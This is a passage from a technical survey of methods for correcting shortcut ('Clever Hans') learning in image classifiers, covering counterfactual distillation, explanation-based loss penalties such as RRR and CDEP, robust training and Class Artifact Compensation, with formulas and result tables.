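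All of these corrections need an explanation that shows the shortcut. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where heatmaps didn't show it. A network classified rat ovarian follicles as primordial, with a single layer of granulosa cells around the egg, or growing, with several layers. It was highly accurate on the test set, but its heatmaps didn't highlight the cell layers or make clear what it was using instead.

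The researchers looked at counterfactuals, images altered just enough to change a classifier's answer. The software often turned a primordial follicle into a growing one by making it larger without adding cells. A classifier trained on the same follicles was relying on size. Heatmaps couldn't easily reveal this because they show where the evidence is but not which property of it matters.

Changing pixels directly tends to produce tiny alterations that flip the answer but are invisible to a person. The software instead uses a generative model g, which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic image. It starts from the z that reproduces the original and repeats the step

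z ← z + η ∇_z f_target(g(z))

where f_target is the classifier's confidence in the other class and η is a small step size. The 2023 version stops at a confidence of 0.8 instead of 0.5, because images right at the boundary would hardly move it during retraining. If the search goes much further, the result may no longer resemble the original.

A teacher, usually meant to be a human expert, then compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed. If the follicle gained cell layers, the counterfactual is true and gets the new label, but if the follicle only grew, the counterfactual is false and keeps the old label. The software adds the labelled images to the training set, retrains the classifier and generates new counterfactuals from it. This procedure is called counterfactual knowledge distillation. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating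 Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that uses a different generator. The pseudocode in that paper adds only the false counterfactuals, although the method as described in the text adds both kinds.

In the horse library, this could supply the examples that CAIPI's horse corrections leave out. For a classifier using the corner rule, the easiest way to turn a cow into a "horse" should be to add a watermark. The teacher would see that the picture still shows a cow, and the watermarked picture would join the training set labeled as a cow. Starting from watermarked horses would similarly produce horses without watermarks. The teacher doesn't need to know about the watermark beforehand or outline it.

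The share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts also measures progress:

feedback accuracy = accepted counterfactuals / all counterfactuals

The software generates these from validation pictures and keeps the version of the classifier with the highest share. A network that uses only the corner rule would have a feedback accuracy near zero if the generator changed only the watermark, even though its ordinary accuracy was 97.5%.

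Reviewing thousands of pairs would take a person a long time. The 2023 version can cluster the changes, much as SpRAy clusters heatmaps, so that an expert can reject whole groups at once. To make large experiments practical, the researchers mostly proposed an "oracle" teacher, a second network trained on data without the shortcut. In practice, anyone with such data could train the classifier on it directly. Human feedback gave comparable results in one of the 2023 experiments, which is encouraging but limited evidence that the method works with real users.

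### Gender classification in 2026

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) compared CAIPI and RRR on photographs that each show one person. The photographs came from MS COCO, a public image collection, with 1,198 used for training and 257 for testing. The researchers were concerned that networks would judge gender from the surroundings. In each round, the software chose five images that the network was either uncertain or confident about. CAIPI distorted the colours outside the person's outline instead of inserting noise, and RRR penalised the network for relying on that area. A hybrid method made the altered copies, then trained on them with RRR.

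The table shows selected results for EfficientNet-B0. The background column gives the share of the heatmap's total brightness that fell outside the person.

| Method | Images chosen | Copies | Accuracy | Background | Errors on men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 74.58% | 0.74 | 46.2% / 53.8% |
| CAIPI | Uncertain | 1 | 75.42% | 0.70 | 47.2% / 52.8% |
| CAIPI | Uncertain | 5 | 71.19% | 0.82 | 51.3% / 48.7% |
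| CAIPI | Confident | 5 | 66.10% | 0.58 | 48.0% / 52.0% |
| RRR | Confident | – | 72.35% | 0.64 | 47.0% / 53.0% |
| Hybrid | Confident | 1 | 74.85% | 0.54 | 46.8% / 53.2% |
| Hybrid | Confident | 5 | 72.18% | 0.49 | 46.7% / 53.3% |

The hybrid with one copy had the best trade-off, moving much of the heatmap onto the person without lowering accuracy. CAIPI's highest accuracy was only 0.84 points above the baseline, or about two test images, which could easily be chance. The background figures aren't strictly comparable between methods, because CAIPI's come from Grad-CAM, while the RRR and hybrid figures in this table come from an explanation module built into the network.

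Satriani and colleagues interpret the more even split of errors as a gain in fairness. But with five copies of confident images, CAIPI also made many more errors. Misclassified women rose from about 13.7% to 17.6% of all test images, and misclassified men from 11.7% to 16.3%. The gap narrowed slightly because errors rose more for men than for women.

The study also doesn't test the network on changed backgrounds, so it can't show whether accuracy fell because the network stopped using a shortcut or because its useful features were damaged. The outlines included clothing, so the network could still use stereotypes about dress. Since the feedback came from MS COCO's ready-made outlines, the study provides little evidence of how well people would correct the model.

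*Talking Back* (2025) describes two other approaches. FRANK lets a user reject or modify an explanation, and in a form of interactive learning, the software presents a counterfactual to challenge an expert's example.

### When the loop fails

Teso and Kersting (2018) warn in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, an earlier version of their paper, that a model with little training may give arbitrarily bad explanations. These prompt users to make corrections but can also draw their attention to irrelevant parts of the example, so Teso and Kersting recommend hiding explanations for the first several rounds.

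A user may also never see the examples that need correcting. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) demonstrated this with 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points forming 25 small clusters. An SVM that started with a handful of labels found a few red clusters and confidently labelled the others blue. The software chose uncertain points for the user to label, so it kept choosing ones near the clusters it had already found. Predictions and explanations near those clusters would soon look good, and a user could conclude that the model worked everywhere.

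A network that relies on a shortcut, such as a watermark on horse images, will usually be confident about images that contain it, so a search for uncertain images will tend to miss the ones it gets right for the wrong reasons. This may be why confident images worked better in most of Satriani and colleagues' comparisons, although active learning usually favours uncertain ones.

Popordanoska and colleagues' remedy is to summarise the model's behaviour over the whole dataset and let the user choose the examples. Their software divided the points into ten groups and showed a typical point from each with its predicted label. Simulated users then picked a group with many errors and supplied a misclassified point from it. With the same number of labels, this produced a better classifier than the alternatives, but the advantage was smaller when users chose groups at random. The test used only one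 artificial dataset, and a real user might have more trouble finding the errors.

Finally, some shortcuts can't be randomised separately from the object. Teso, Stammer and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights a red sports car. The model might be responding to the car, its type or its colour. If the user marks the region as irrelevant, CAIPI replaces the whole car, including the evidence the model should use. The same problem arises with a follicle's size or the colour cast on a tissue slide.

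Counterfactuals can alter such properties without a mask, but the generator has to change the shortcut without changing the class. If it turns a watermarked horse into an unmarked cow, the teacher will accept the change because the animal really is different, and the new image will fit the old correlation between watermark and class. Bender and colleagues chose their 2025 generator partly because it avoids converting images from one large group to another in this way.

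## Penalising the use of marked input regions

CAIPI turns a user's mark on the watermark into extra training pictures. Developers can also put the mark directly into the loss, so that training reduces the network's sensitivity to that corner. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this with input gradients. For one picture, their right-for-the-right-reasons loss (RRR) has the form

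L = −log p_true + λ Σ_d (m_d g_d)²

where p_true is the probability the network gives to the correct class and g_d is the input gradient at input d. The mask m_d is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The full loss also includes weight decay, a small penalty on the squared weights that keeps the network's function smooth.

Suppose an input has three features, the gradient is (0.2, −0.1, 0.9) and a person has marked the third feature. The mask is (0, 0, 1), so only the third gradient counts and the penalty is 0.9² = 0.81. With λ = 10, this adds 8.1 to the loss. If training reduces the third gradient to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.01. A picture without a mask adds no penalty, so users needn't mark every picture.

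Ross and colleagues penalised gradients on the marked inputs. They considered enlarging the gradients on relevant features instead, but those gradients should often be small when an example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked inputs, because people's masks may be imprecise.

### Choosing the gradient, the measure and the weight

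The penalty can apply to the gradient of a probability, a log-probability or a raw score. With two classes, let z be the raw score for "horse", z′ its slope at some pixel and p the resulting probability. The slope of p is p(1 − p)z′, which is only 0.0099z′ at p = 0.99, so penalising it would have almost no effect on a network made confident by the watermark. Ross and colleagues instead penalise the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all the classes. The slope of that sum here is (1 − 2p)z′, or −0.98z′ at p = 0.99, so the penalty stays strong for confident predictions, though it vanishes at p = 0.5, where the network is undecided. Penalising log-probabilities worked best in their tests.

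In Reveal to Revise, Pahde and colleagues use the raw score of the predicted class and replace the squared norm with a cosine similarity:

(|g| · m) / (‖g‖ ‖m‖)

The cosine is 0.97 in the three-feature case. If training divided the whole gradient by ten, the squared penalty would fall from 0.81 to 0.0081 even though the third feature still mattered most, but the cosine would stay at 0.97. The cosine would fall to 0.37 if the first two gradients grew tenfold and the third stayed at 0.9. The researchers chose the cosine to make training more stable, because gradients in deep networks vary a lot.

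Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ, since the validation pictures usually contain the shortcut too. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal. In their test, accuracy was also highest at this point, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. If λ is too small, the network keeps the shortcut or mixes it with the intended rule. If λ is too large, the labels have little effect on training and the network does no better than guessing.

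Their main image test was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in the corner whose shade reveals the class only in training. Teso and Kersting later added the same kind of patch to clothing pictures. A small network reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary digits and 55% on the decoy version. With the squares marked in every training picture, RRR raised accuracy on the decoy version to the level reached on ordinary digits.

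### Training several models without masks

Ross and colleagues also describe a variant for when nobody can say which features are wrong. It trains a series of models and makes each one avoid the features that the earlier ones used:

1. Train a model with no masks.
2. For each example, mask every feature whose gradient is at least a set share, often 0.67, of the largest gradient.
3. Train a new model with the RRR penalty on those masks.
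4. Add the new model's strongest features to the masks and repeat.
5. Stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change, and let an expert choose among the models.

In the three-feature case, the cut-off is 0.67 × 0.9 ≈ 0.60, so only the third feature gets a mask. If the next model's gradient were (0.8, 0.1, 0), the first feature would also get one.

On the coloured grids that Teso and Kersting later reused, the first model learned the corner rule and the second learned the top-row rule. The third had no rule left to learn and did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, but by the last round the networks were sometimes using the grey squares again.

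The order of the models depends on which features are easiest for the network to learn, so the first model is not necessarily the right one. If the first horse network used the animal, the procedure would mask the animal and push the second network towards the watermark. The expert therefore has to choose among the models.

### Penalties built on other explanations

The same kind of loss works with any explanation method that training can differentiate. In *Interpretations are useful* (2019), Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition, which splits the network's score into two parts:

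f(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

β is the contribution of a chosen group of features, such as the watermark's pixels, and γ is everything else. The software calculates the split layer by layer as the picture passes through the network. Contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP) then penalises the difference between β and the value a person considers right, which is zero for a watermark. Unlike a gradient, β estimates how much the region contributes to the present score. It can also cover interactions, where two features matter only together.

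The split needs separate rules for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) warns that this may make CDEP difficult or impossible to use with some architectures, including attention-based networks. Pahde and colleagues could not use CDEP with EfficientNet because the existing software didn't support that network.

Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) starts from the regions a network should use. A person marks the animal, and training rewards the network for a heatmap that matches. One version computes

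L_HINT = mean over pictures of ‖h(x) − r(x)‖²

where h is a Grad-CAM heatmap scaled to between 0 and 1 and r is 1 on the relevant region. Finding the right region can be harder than spotting a wrong one, and a network can look at the animal while still using the watermark. According to Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, the original HINT loss penalised differences in how the person and the network ranked regions, so results from the squared-error version may not apply to it.

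Shao and colleagues proposed Right for Better Reasons (RBR) in 2021. It uses influence functions, which estimate how altering a training example would change the trained weights. RBR multiplies this influence by the input gradient at each marked pixel, then squares and sums the results. The penalty is therefore large where a marked pixel affects both what the network learns and what it predicts. Computing the penalty requires second derivatives, which make training slow.

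### Comparing the methods

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods on Decoy MNIST and a version of it with pictures of clothing. Every method used the same small convolutional network, and the results are averages over five runs. When trained on images without the decoy grey squares, the network reached 98.8% accuracy on digits and 89.1% on clothing.

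| Method | Digits | Clothing | Change on digits with meaningless masks | Training time on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | – | 96 s |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | +3.3 points | 492 s |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | −4.2 points | 291 s |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | −22.1 points | 1,009 s |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | +17.8 points | 451 s |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | +4.1 points | 286 s |
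| CAIPI's altered copies | 98.9% | 87.7% | +0.3 points | 178 s |

RRR removed the whole loss on both datasets. These results are somewhat optimistic, though, because the researchers chose λ by test accuracy, which a developer without shortcut-free data couldn't do. The best values on digits ranged from 1 for RRR with Grad-CAM to 1,000,000 for CDEP, so a weight that suits one explanation method is a poor guide to the right weight for another.

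The meaningless masks covered a small area that contained neither the digit nor the square. Correcting that area should have changed nothing, but CDEP gained 17.8 points, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct masks. CDEP's improvement on digits is therefore poor evidence that it used the feedback. RBR's average fell by 22.1 points, but its results varied greatly between runs, and the researchers suspect that training sometimes collapsed.

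When masks covered only half of each square, RRR's gain fell only from 19.9 to 19.6 points, while CAIPI's fell from 20.0 to 6.7 because its copies still showed the other half. RRR also needed only a few dozen masks on these datasets, considerably fewer than CAIPI.

Most of these runs applied the correction from the start of training. In a test closer to an actual repair, Friedrich and colleagues first trained the network for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, without any correction. They then applied each method, and all except CDEP and RBR restored the network's accuracy. With RRR, accuracy dropped sharply before it recovered, so a developer who stopped early could wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

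In the ISIC 2019 skin images, the known artifact is coloured patches. None of the methods raised accuracy on images without these patches above the uncorrected model's 88.4%.

### When explanation methods disagree

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the grey square each heatmap highlighted. To compute their wrong-reason score, they set negative values to zero, scaled the rest to between 0 and 1, and took the share of marked pixels above a threshold. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) extended the comparison to networks trained with several penalties at once. The table shows scores for Decoy MNIST, with the explanation methods in the rows. One of these methods, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the picture.

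| Heatmap | No correction | RRR | RRR with Grad-CAM | RBR | All three penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 37.7% | 27.9% |

A network corrected under one explanation method can still look wrong under another. With RRR, the input gradients show no use of the square, but LIME still highlights about a third of it. Combining the penalties lowered most of the scores without reducing accuracy, which was 98.3% with all three.

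The follow-up concludes that the corrected networks still rely on wrong reasons. The accuracy figures make this doubtful for RRR, whose network did as well on randomly shaded squares as the one that had never seen a misleading square. The score counts a pixel as highlighted whether it is just above the threshold or far above it, so a small remaining effect can look large. LIME may also highlight the square when the network isn't using it. The typology reports the opposite error, in which a Grad-CAM heatmap didn't highlight the square although the uncorrected network was clearly using it.

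### Why a low penalty doesn't prove a repair

Since researchers have manipulated attribution maps without changing predictions, Anders and colleagues see no guarantee that penalties on explanations correct a model. With gradients, a simple case shows how a penalty could miss a shortcut. Let t be the opacity of the horse library's watermark, from 0 when it is absent to 1 when it is fully visible, and suppose the horse score includes the term

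s(t) = 3t² − 2t³

Its slope is 6t − 6t², which is zero at t = 0 and t = 1. Every training picture has one of these two values, so the RRR penalty is exactly zero. Adding the watermark still raises the score by 1, because the score rises only at opacities between 0 and 1, which never occur in training.

Heo and colleagues found the same problem in a small network trained on points with two features, the second being the shortcut. The gradient penalty made the decision boundary almost vertical at every training point, as intended, but the boundary curved between those points. Strong weight decay straightened it.

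They also analysed the problem using Gaussian processes, a statistical model of smooth functions. Each function has a length scale, the distance over which it can change noticeably. They showed that a function whose slope along the shortcut is zero at every training point can still change with the shortcut, unless the length scale is very long. In a neural network, weight decay smooths the response to all features together, so it can also weaken the response to useful ones. The proof doesn't cover neural networks directly, although the small network behaved as predicted.

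These cases don't show that RRR usually fails, since it did restore accuracy on the randomly shaded squares.

### Changing the marked region during training

Heo and colleagues therefore train the network on inputs in which the marked region itself changes. Their loss is

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + α max ℓ(f(x + m ∘ ε), y), where every |ε_d| ≤ κ

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss and y is the correct label. The software looks for the change ε inside the mask that makes the prediction worst, then trains the network to give the correct label despite that change. κ limits the size of the change, and α sets the weight of the extra term.

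In the opacity example, a κ of 1 lets the software remove the watermark from a horse picture. If the user has also masked the corner in cow pictures, the software can add a watermark there, which supplies the group missing from the horse library. With a κ of 0.1, it could only fade a full watermark to an opacity of 0.9, which lowers s(t) by 0.028. The allowed change therefore has to be large enough to add or remove the artifact completely.

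Finding the worst change exactly is usually impractical. Random noise is the simplest approximation. An adversarial search follows the gradient towards a harmful change but can miss the worst one. Interval bound propagation calculates limits on the output for every allowed change at once. These limits are guaranteed, but the method works best in networks with fewer than four layers.

Adding random noise to the marked region works less well when the region is large. In Heo and colleagues' linear example, D irrelevant features all equal the label and one relevant feature is a noisy version of it. The relevant feature gets a weight of K/(K + D), where K measures its precision. With K = 10, this weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.09 for 100, because independent noise in many features averages out.

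Adding the gradient penalty can help. The researchers tested this on two datasets. One was a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy filled half the picture and randomly swapped places with the digit. The other was the sugar beet leaves with their backgrounds replaced by an average colour. "Worst class" here means the class with the lowest accuracy, not a combination of class and shortcut.

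| Training | Digits, average | Digits, worst class | Leaves, average | Leaves, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.1% | 10.5% | 71.3% | 54.8% |
| RRR | 72.5% | 46.2% | 72.4% | 68.2% |
| CDEP | 14.5% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 54.2% |
| Adversarial search | 67.6% | 51.4% | 79.8% | 78.5% |
| Interval bounds | 68.1% | 47.6% | 76.6% | 73.8% |
| Adversarial search + RRR | 96.9% | 95.8% | 79.4% | 76.7% |
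| Interval bounds + RRR | 96.9% | 95.0% | 81.7% | 80.1% |

On the digits, the gradients help explain the large gain. RRR made the network almost insensitive to the decoy but also weakened its response to the digit, leaving the decoy's gradient at 26% of the digit's. Interval bounds reduced that ratio to 5% but left a much larger gradient on the decoy than RRR did. Combining the two kept both the ratio and the decoy's gradient low. On the leaves, adding RRR to the adversarial search slightly lowered accuracy, so combining methods isn't always better.

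Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, return to the gradient but penalise its largest value in a neighbourhood of each training example:

λ max ‖m ∘ ∇f(x + m ∘ ξ)‖, where ‖ξ‖ < ε

This is called robustly right for the right reasons, or R4. In the opacity example, RRR measures a slope of zero at t = 0. R4 would measure slopes up to 0.54 with a radius of 0.1 and up to 1.5 with a radius of 0.5, so the hidden dependence now adds to the loss. If the slope never exceeds δ within a distance ε, the score can't change by more than δ × ε over that distance.

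R4 also needs approximations, again based on random samples, adversarial search or interval bounds. The paper's formulas for these approximations measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood, not how large it is. A constant gradient of 0.9 would give zero, so training still needs the ordinary RRR penalty to discourage it.

On the leaves, the interval version of R4 reached a worst-class accuracy of 82.3%, compared with 76.0% for interval bounds plus RRR and 64.8% for RRR alone. The random version averaged 67.2% across the two classes, below the uncorrected network's 70.8%. Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 can work with masks on 20% of the training examples. On Decoy MNIST, the interval version kept its accuracy until they had removed every mask. Two of the three researchers also worked on the 2023 method, so this isn't an independent test of that approach. Ghitu and colleagues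 give no interval results for their largest image task or for text, where they used the random and adversarial versions, which offer no guarantee.

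## Fine-tuning with the artifact added to every class

A gradient penalty raises the loss when the network uses the watermark, but the watermark still perfectly predicts "horse" in the training pictures. Developers can instead add the watermark to pictures of cows until it is as common there as in pictures of horses, so that it no longer predicts either class. A network that keeps relying on it will then get many training pictures wrong, which raises the loss, and further training pushes the weights towards other features.

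Anders and colleagues based augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC) on this idea. The method fine-tunes a network that already relies on the artifact, using examples from all classes with the artifact added and their labels unchanged. In the horse library, this adds the missing pictures of watermarked cows, which CAIPI couldn't supply by correcting horse pictures.

### Modelling the artifact

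The software needs a function h that turns a clean example into one with the artifact. Anders and colleagues choose the h that minimises the average of

‖h(x⁻) − x⁺‖²

over all pairs of a clean example x⁻ and an artifact example x⁺. The simplest choice adds a fixed vector, h(x) = x + v. Minimising the distance then gives

v = mean of x⁺ − mean of x⁻

with both means taken within the class that has the artifact. This is the same difference of means as in the pattern-based CAV.

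A case with two features shows why adding v works. Suppose the first feature records the artifact and the second records the real difference between the classes. Half of class A lies at (0, 1), and the other half, which has the artifact, lies at (3, 1). All of class B lies at (0, −1). The second feature separates the classes perfectly, but a linear classifier will also give some weight to the first, because high values occur only in class A. Here v is (3, 0), and adding it to half of class B moves those examples to (3, −1). The first feature now has the same values equally often in both classes, so its best weight is zero. In a test of this kind by Anders and colleagues, further training brought the boundary close to the one the classifier had learned from clean data.

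They prefer adding an artifact to removing it because removal may be impossible. For example, an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it, so they can't be recovered from the image.

### In the picture or in the activations

If the artifact always looks the same, the software can blend it into the picture:

h(x) = (1 − α)x + αz

Here z holds the artifact's pixel values and α is its opacity at each pixel, which is 0 where there is no artifact. A grey pixel of 0.5 under a white watermark (z = 1) with opacity 0.6 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Someone first has to cut the watermark out of an affected picture.

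Blending is harder for an artifact that looks different each time, such as a mannequin's head. The software can then work on the activations at one layer, using a CAV v of length one:

h(a) = a + (c − v · a)v

The target c is the average of v · a over the artifact examples. If v = (0.6, 0.8), a = (2, 1) and c = 5, then v · a = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is 3 short of the target. Adding 3v = (1.8, 2.4) to a gives (3.8, 3.4), whose value along v is 5. The value along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) stays at −1, so the change doesn't affect whatever the network encodes in that direction.

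Fine-tuning updates only the layers after the one with the CAV. The layers up to and including that one stay frozen because, if they changed, v might no longer represent the artifact.

### How often to add it

Suppose classes A and B have 100 pictures each, with the artifact on 40 pictures in class A and none in class B. Anders and colleagues' procedure for activations applies h to each example with a fixed probability, regardless of class. If that probability is 0.5, about 30 of the 60 clean pictures in class A and 50 of the 100 in class B gain the artifact. Class A then still has about 70 of the 120 pictures with the artifact.

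| Artifact added to | Class A with artifact | Class B with artifact | Class A's share of artifact pictures | Class A's share of clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0 | 100% | 37.5% |
| Both classes, probability 0.5 | 70 | 50 | 58.3% | 37.5% |
| Both classes, probability 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% | no clean pictures |
| 40 pictures of class B only | 40 | 40 | 50% | 50% |

Partial addition weakens the shortcut a lot, since a network that always predicted "A" when the artifact was present would now be wrong on 42% of those pictures. But a missing artifact is still as good a sign of class B as before, because random addition puts the artifact on the same fraction of clean pictures in each class. Adding it with probability 1 removes the correlation completely but leaves no clean pictures for fine-tuning, even though the network may later be used mostly on clean ones.

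Making the artifact equally common in the two classes avoids both problems. In the horse library, that means adding the watermark to 950 of the 1,000 cow pictures. If it were instead added to each picture at random with a probability of 0.5, horses would make up 975 of the 1,475 watermarked pictures, or 66%.

### Tests on digits and ImageNet

Anders and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digits. They trained a small network for 10 epochs on data where 20% of the examples of one digit had a distinct colour and all other examples were white. They then trained it for another 10 epochs with the same colour rate in every class, so that 20% of the examples of each digit had that colour. They repeated the experiment for each of the ten digits.

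Accuracy on test digits with the original colouring was about 99% both before and after the correction. When every test digit had the colour, accuracy hardly changed for some uncorrected networks but fell to about 10% for others, the level expected from guessing. After fine-tuning, all the networks did nearly as well on the fully coloured digits as on the original ones. This was an easy case for the method because the researchers knew the exact colour and didn't have to estimate it.

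The next test used ImageNet, a public collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Anders and colleagues took a trained VGG16 and fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on 100 of the classes, with an artifact pasted into 20% or 50% of the training pictures. They fine-tuned a baseline network in the same way but without the artifact. They compared the two networks on ordinary validation pictures and on copies of all those pictures with the artifact added.

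| Artifact | Class where it occurred | Effect of A-ClArC on the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in Chinese characters | Carton | Clear gain |
| Puzzle-cut pattern | Jigsaw puzzle | Large gain, to about 50% accuracy |
| Mannequin head | Stole (a long shawl) | Slight gain |
| Watermark in the corner | Garbage truck | Very slight gain at best |
| Small company watermark | Carton and many others | No visible gain |
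| Rounded picture corners | Stole | No visible gain |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures didn't visibly fall in any of these cases. Where A-ClArC made little difference, it was usually because adding the artifact had done the baseline little harm.

The puzzle pattern may not be a shortcut, because in many of these pictures it is the only thing that identifies the class, as Anders and colleagues acknowledge. A network that ignores it may stop recognising jigsaw puzzles. Average accuracy would hardly show this, since one class in 100 accounts for only about one percentage point.

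They then repeated the fine-tuning with CAVs at the input and at layers 4 and 10, again for 10 epochs on 100 classes. With a probability of 50%, the software replaced the activations with an equal mix of the original activations and the CAV (a "contribution" of 50%). Unlike the formula above, this also halved the activations in every direction other than v.

The corrected networks did as well as the baseline on ordinary pictures and far better on the poisoned set for all four artifacts. At the best layer, their accuracy on the poisoned set came close to their accuracy on ordinary pictures. The puzzle pattern was easiest to correct at the input, while the more complex mannequin head was easiest to correct at layer 10.

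However, the researchers also used the CAV to poison the validation set. The results therefore show that the networks learned to ignore that vector, but not that the vector represented the artifact. The only evidence that it did comes from heatmaps of a few example pictures. In a puzzle picture of a panda, relevance moved from the cut lines to the panda's head, and in a picture of a stole, it moved off the mannequin's head and mostly stayed on the fabric. For a coloured pattern in the "ocarina" class, the heatmap showed that the network still used much of the artifact. Anders and colleagues suggest that the pattern varied too much between pictures or that their examples represented it poorly.

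### Removing the direction instead

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) uses the same formula to remove an artifact after training. It takes the target c from clean examples and applies h to every input the network receives. If the clean average is 1, the activations (2, 1) become (1.4, 0.2), and later layers receive the same value along v whether or not the artifact was present. P-ClArC needs no fine-tuning, so it is faster than A-ClArC, but its weights stay fixed, so the later layers can't adapt and learn a better feature as they can in A-ClArC. P-ClArC also discards any useful information along v, and it adds some of the artifact's signal to inputs that are below the clean average.

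Anders and colleagues used only P-ClArC in their tests on skin images and faces. These tests still matter for A-ClArC because both methods depend on the CAV.

In ISIC 2019, coloured plasters appear only beside harmless moles, so a network that relies on them could miss a cancer. The researchers trained a VGG16 to 82.15% accuracy on held-out images, then added the plaster CAV to the training images' activations at layer 10. The average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, while that of "harmless mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. Projection brought them back to 0.96 and 0.52. Because projection removed the same vector the researchers had added, this mainly confirms that the formula works. The heatmaps are more informative about the vector itself. At layer 4, the CAV partly covered the mole, and the correction often made the network use the mole less, whereas at layer 10 the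 CAV covered mostly the plaster, and the network used the mole more.

The results were worse on Adience, a collection of everyday face photographs, where a network with 94.02% accuracy used shirt collars as evidence that a person was male. The researchers fitted the CAV to hand-picked photographs of men with and without collars. Adding it at layer 10 raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94, but projection then lowered it to 0.40 rather than returning it to 0.51. One likely reason is that the CAV also contained other features common among the men with collars, such as uncovered ears. The correction was less reliable in photographs of women, where it sometimes treated long hair or a pearl necklace as a collar.

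| Change in prediction at layer 10 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions that became correct | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| Correct predictions that became wrong | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Overall accuracy fell, because far more predictions had been correct to begin with.

An artifact may also appear only alongside a useful feature. Every ImageNet stole picture with rounded corners shows the same person in the same blue stole. Comparing these pictures with other stole pictures can't separate the corners from that stole, and at layer 10 the correction mainly suppressed the stole. A-ClArC would have the same problem, since it would add "blue stole" to pictures of every class and teach the network to ignore it.

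### Results with the artifact in the images

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, avoided the circular test by adding the artifact to the images themselves. They used pattern-based CAVs at the last convolutional layer and fine-tuned all networks for 10 epochs, including the uncorrected ones. Three of the artifacts were artificial: raised brightness in hand X-rays, an almost invisible message hidden in the pixel values of skin images, and a timestamp on photographs of tench, a fish. The fourth was a real artifact, the collars in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. People with collars in CelebA are rarely blond, so networks used collars as evidence against blond hair.

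The table shows accuracy on images with the artifact, before and after A-ClArC.

| Artifact | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 49.8% → 69.0% | 46.3% → 57.4% | 44.3% → 54.2% |
| Hidden message | 34.9% → 49.5% | 56.8% → 65.0% | 62.9% → 72.8% |
| Timestamp | 43.5% → 60.9% | 52.9% → 63.3% | 53.2% → 69.9% |
| Collar | 82.8% → 90.4% | 58.3% → 62.9% | 58.3% → 60.6% |

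Accuracy rose in all 12 cases, though the 4.6-point gain for collars in ResNet-18 isn't much larger than the uncorrected figure's standard error of 3.2 points. On ordinary test images, A-ClArC usually lowered accuracy by less than three points. The exceptions were the skin images, where accuracy fell by 4.7 points in ResNet-18 and 6.5 in EfficientNet-B0.

A-ClArC beat P-ClArC on the artifact images in eight of the 12 cases. P-ClArC was better for brightness in VGG16, at 77.4%, but on the skin images it reduced EfficientNet-B0's ordinary accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7%. In their 2026 comparison, Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC but not A-ClArC.

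The corrected networks still partly relied on the artifacts. With the hidden message, moving ResNet-18's activations along the CAV still raised the melanoma score for 98% of the affected images, although the average effect had fallen by more than three quarters. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the heatmap fell only from 19.6% to 12.2%. Pahde and colleagues also found in *Reveal to Revise* that A-ClArC barely reduced the relevance on artifacts. They suggest this is because A-ClArC encourages the network to find other features without directly penalising use of the artifact.

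### Choosing the layer and the strength

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose the layer for the correction, and the best layer in VGG16 was different for each of four artifacts. Dreyer and colleagues always used the last convolutional layer but describe the choice of layer as an open question.

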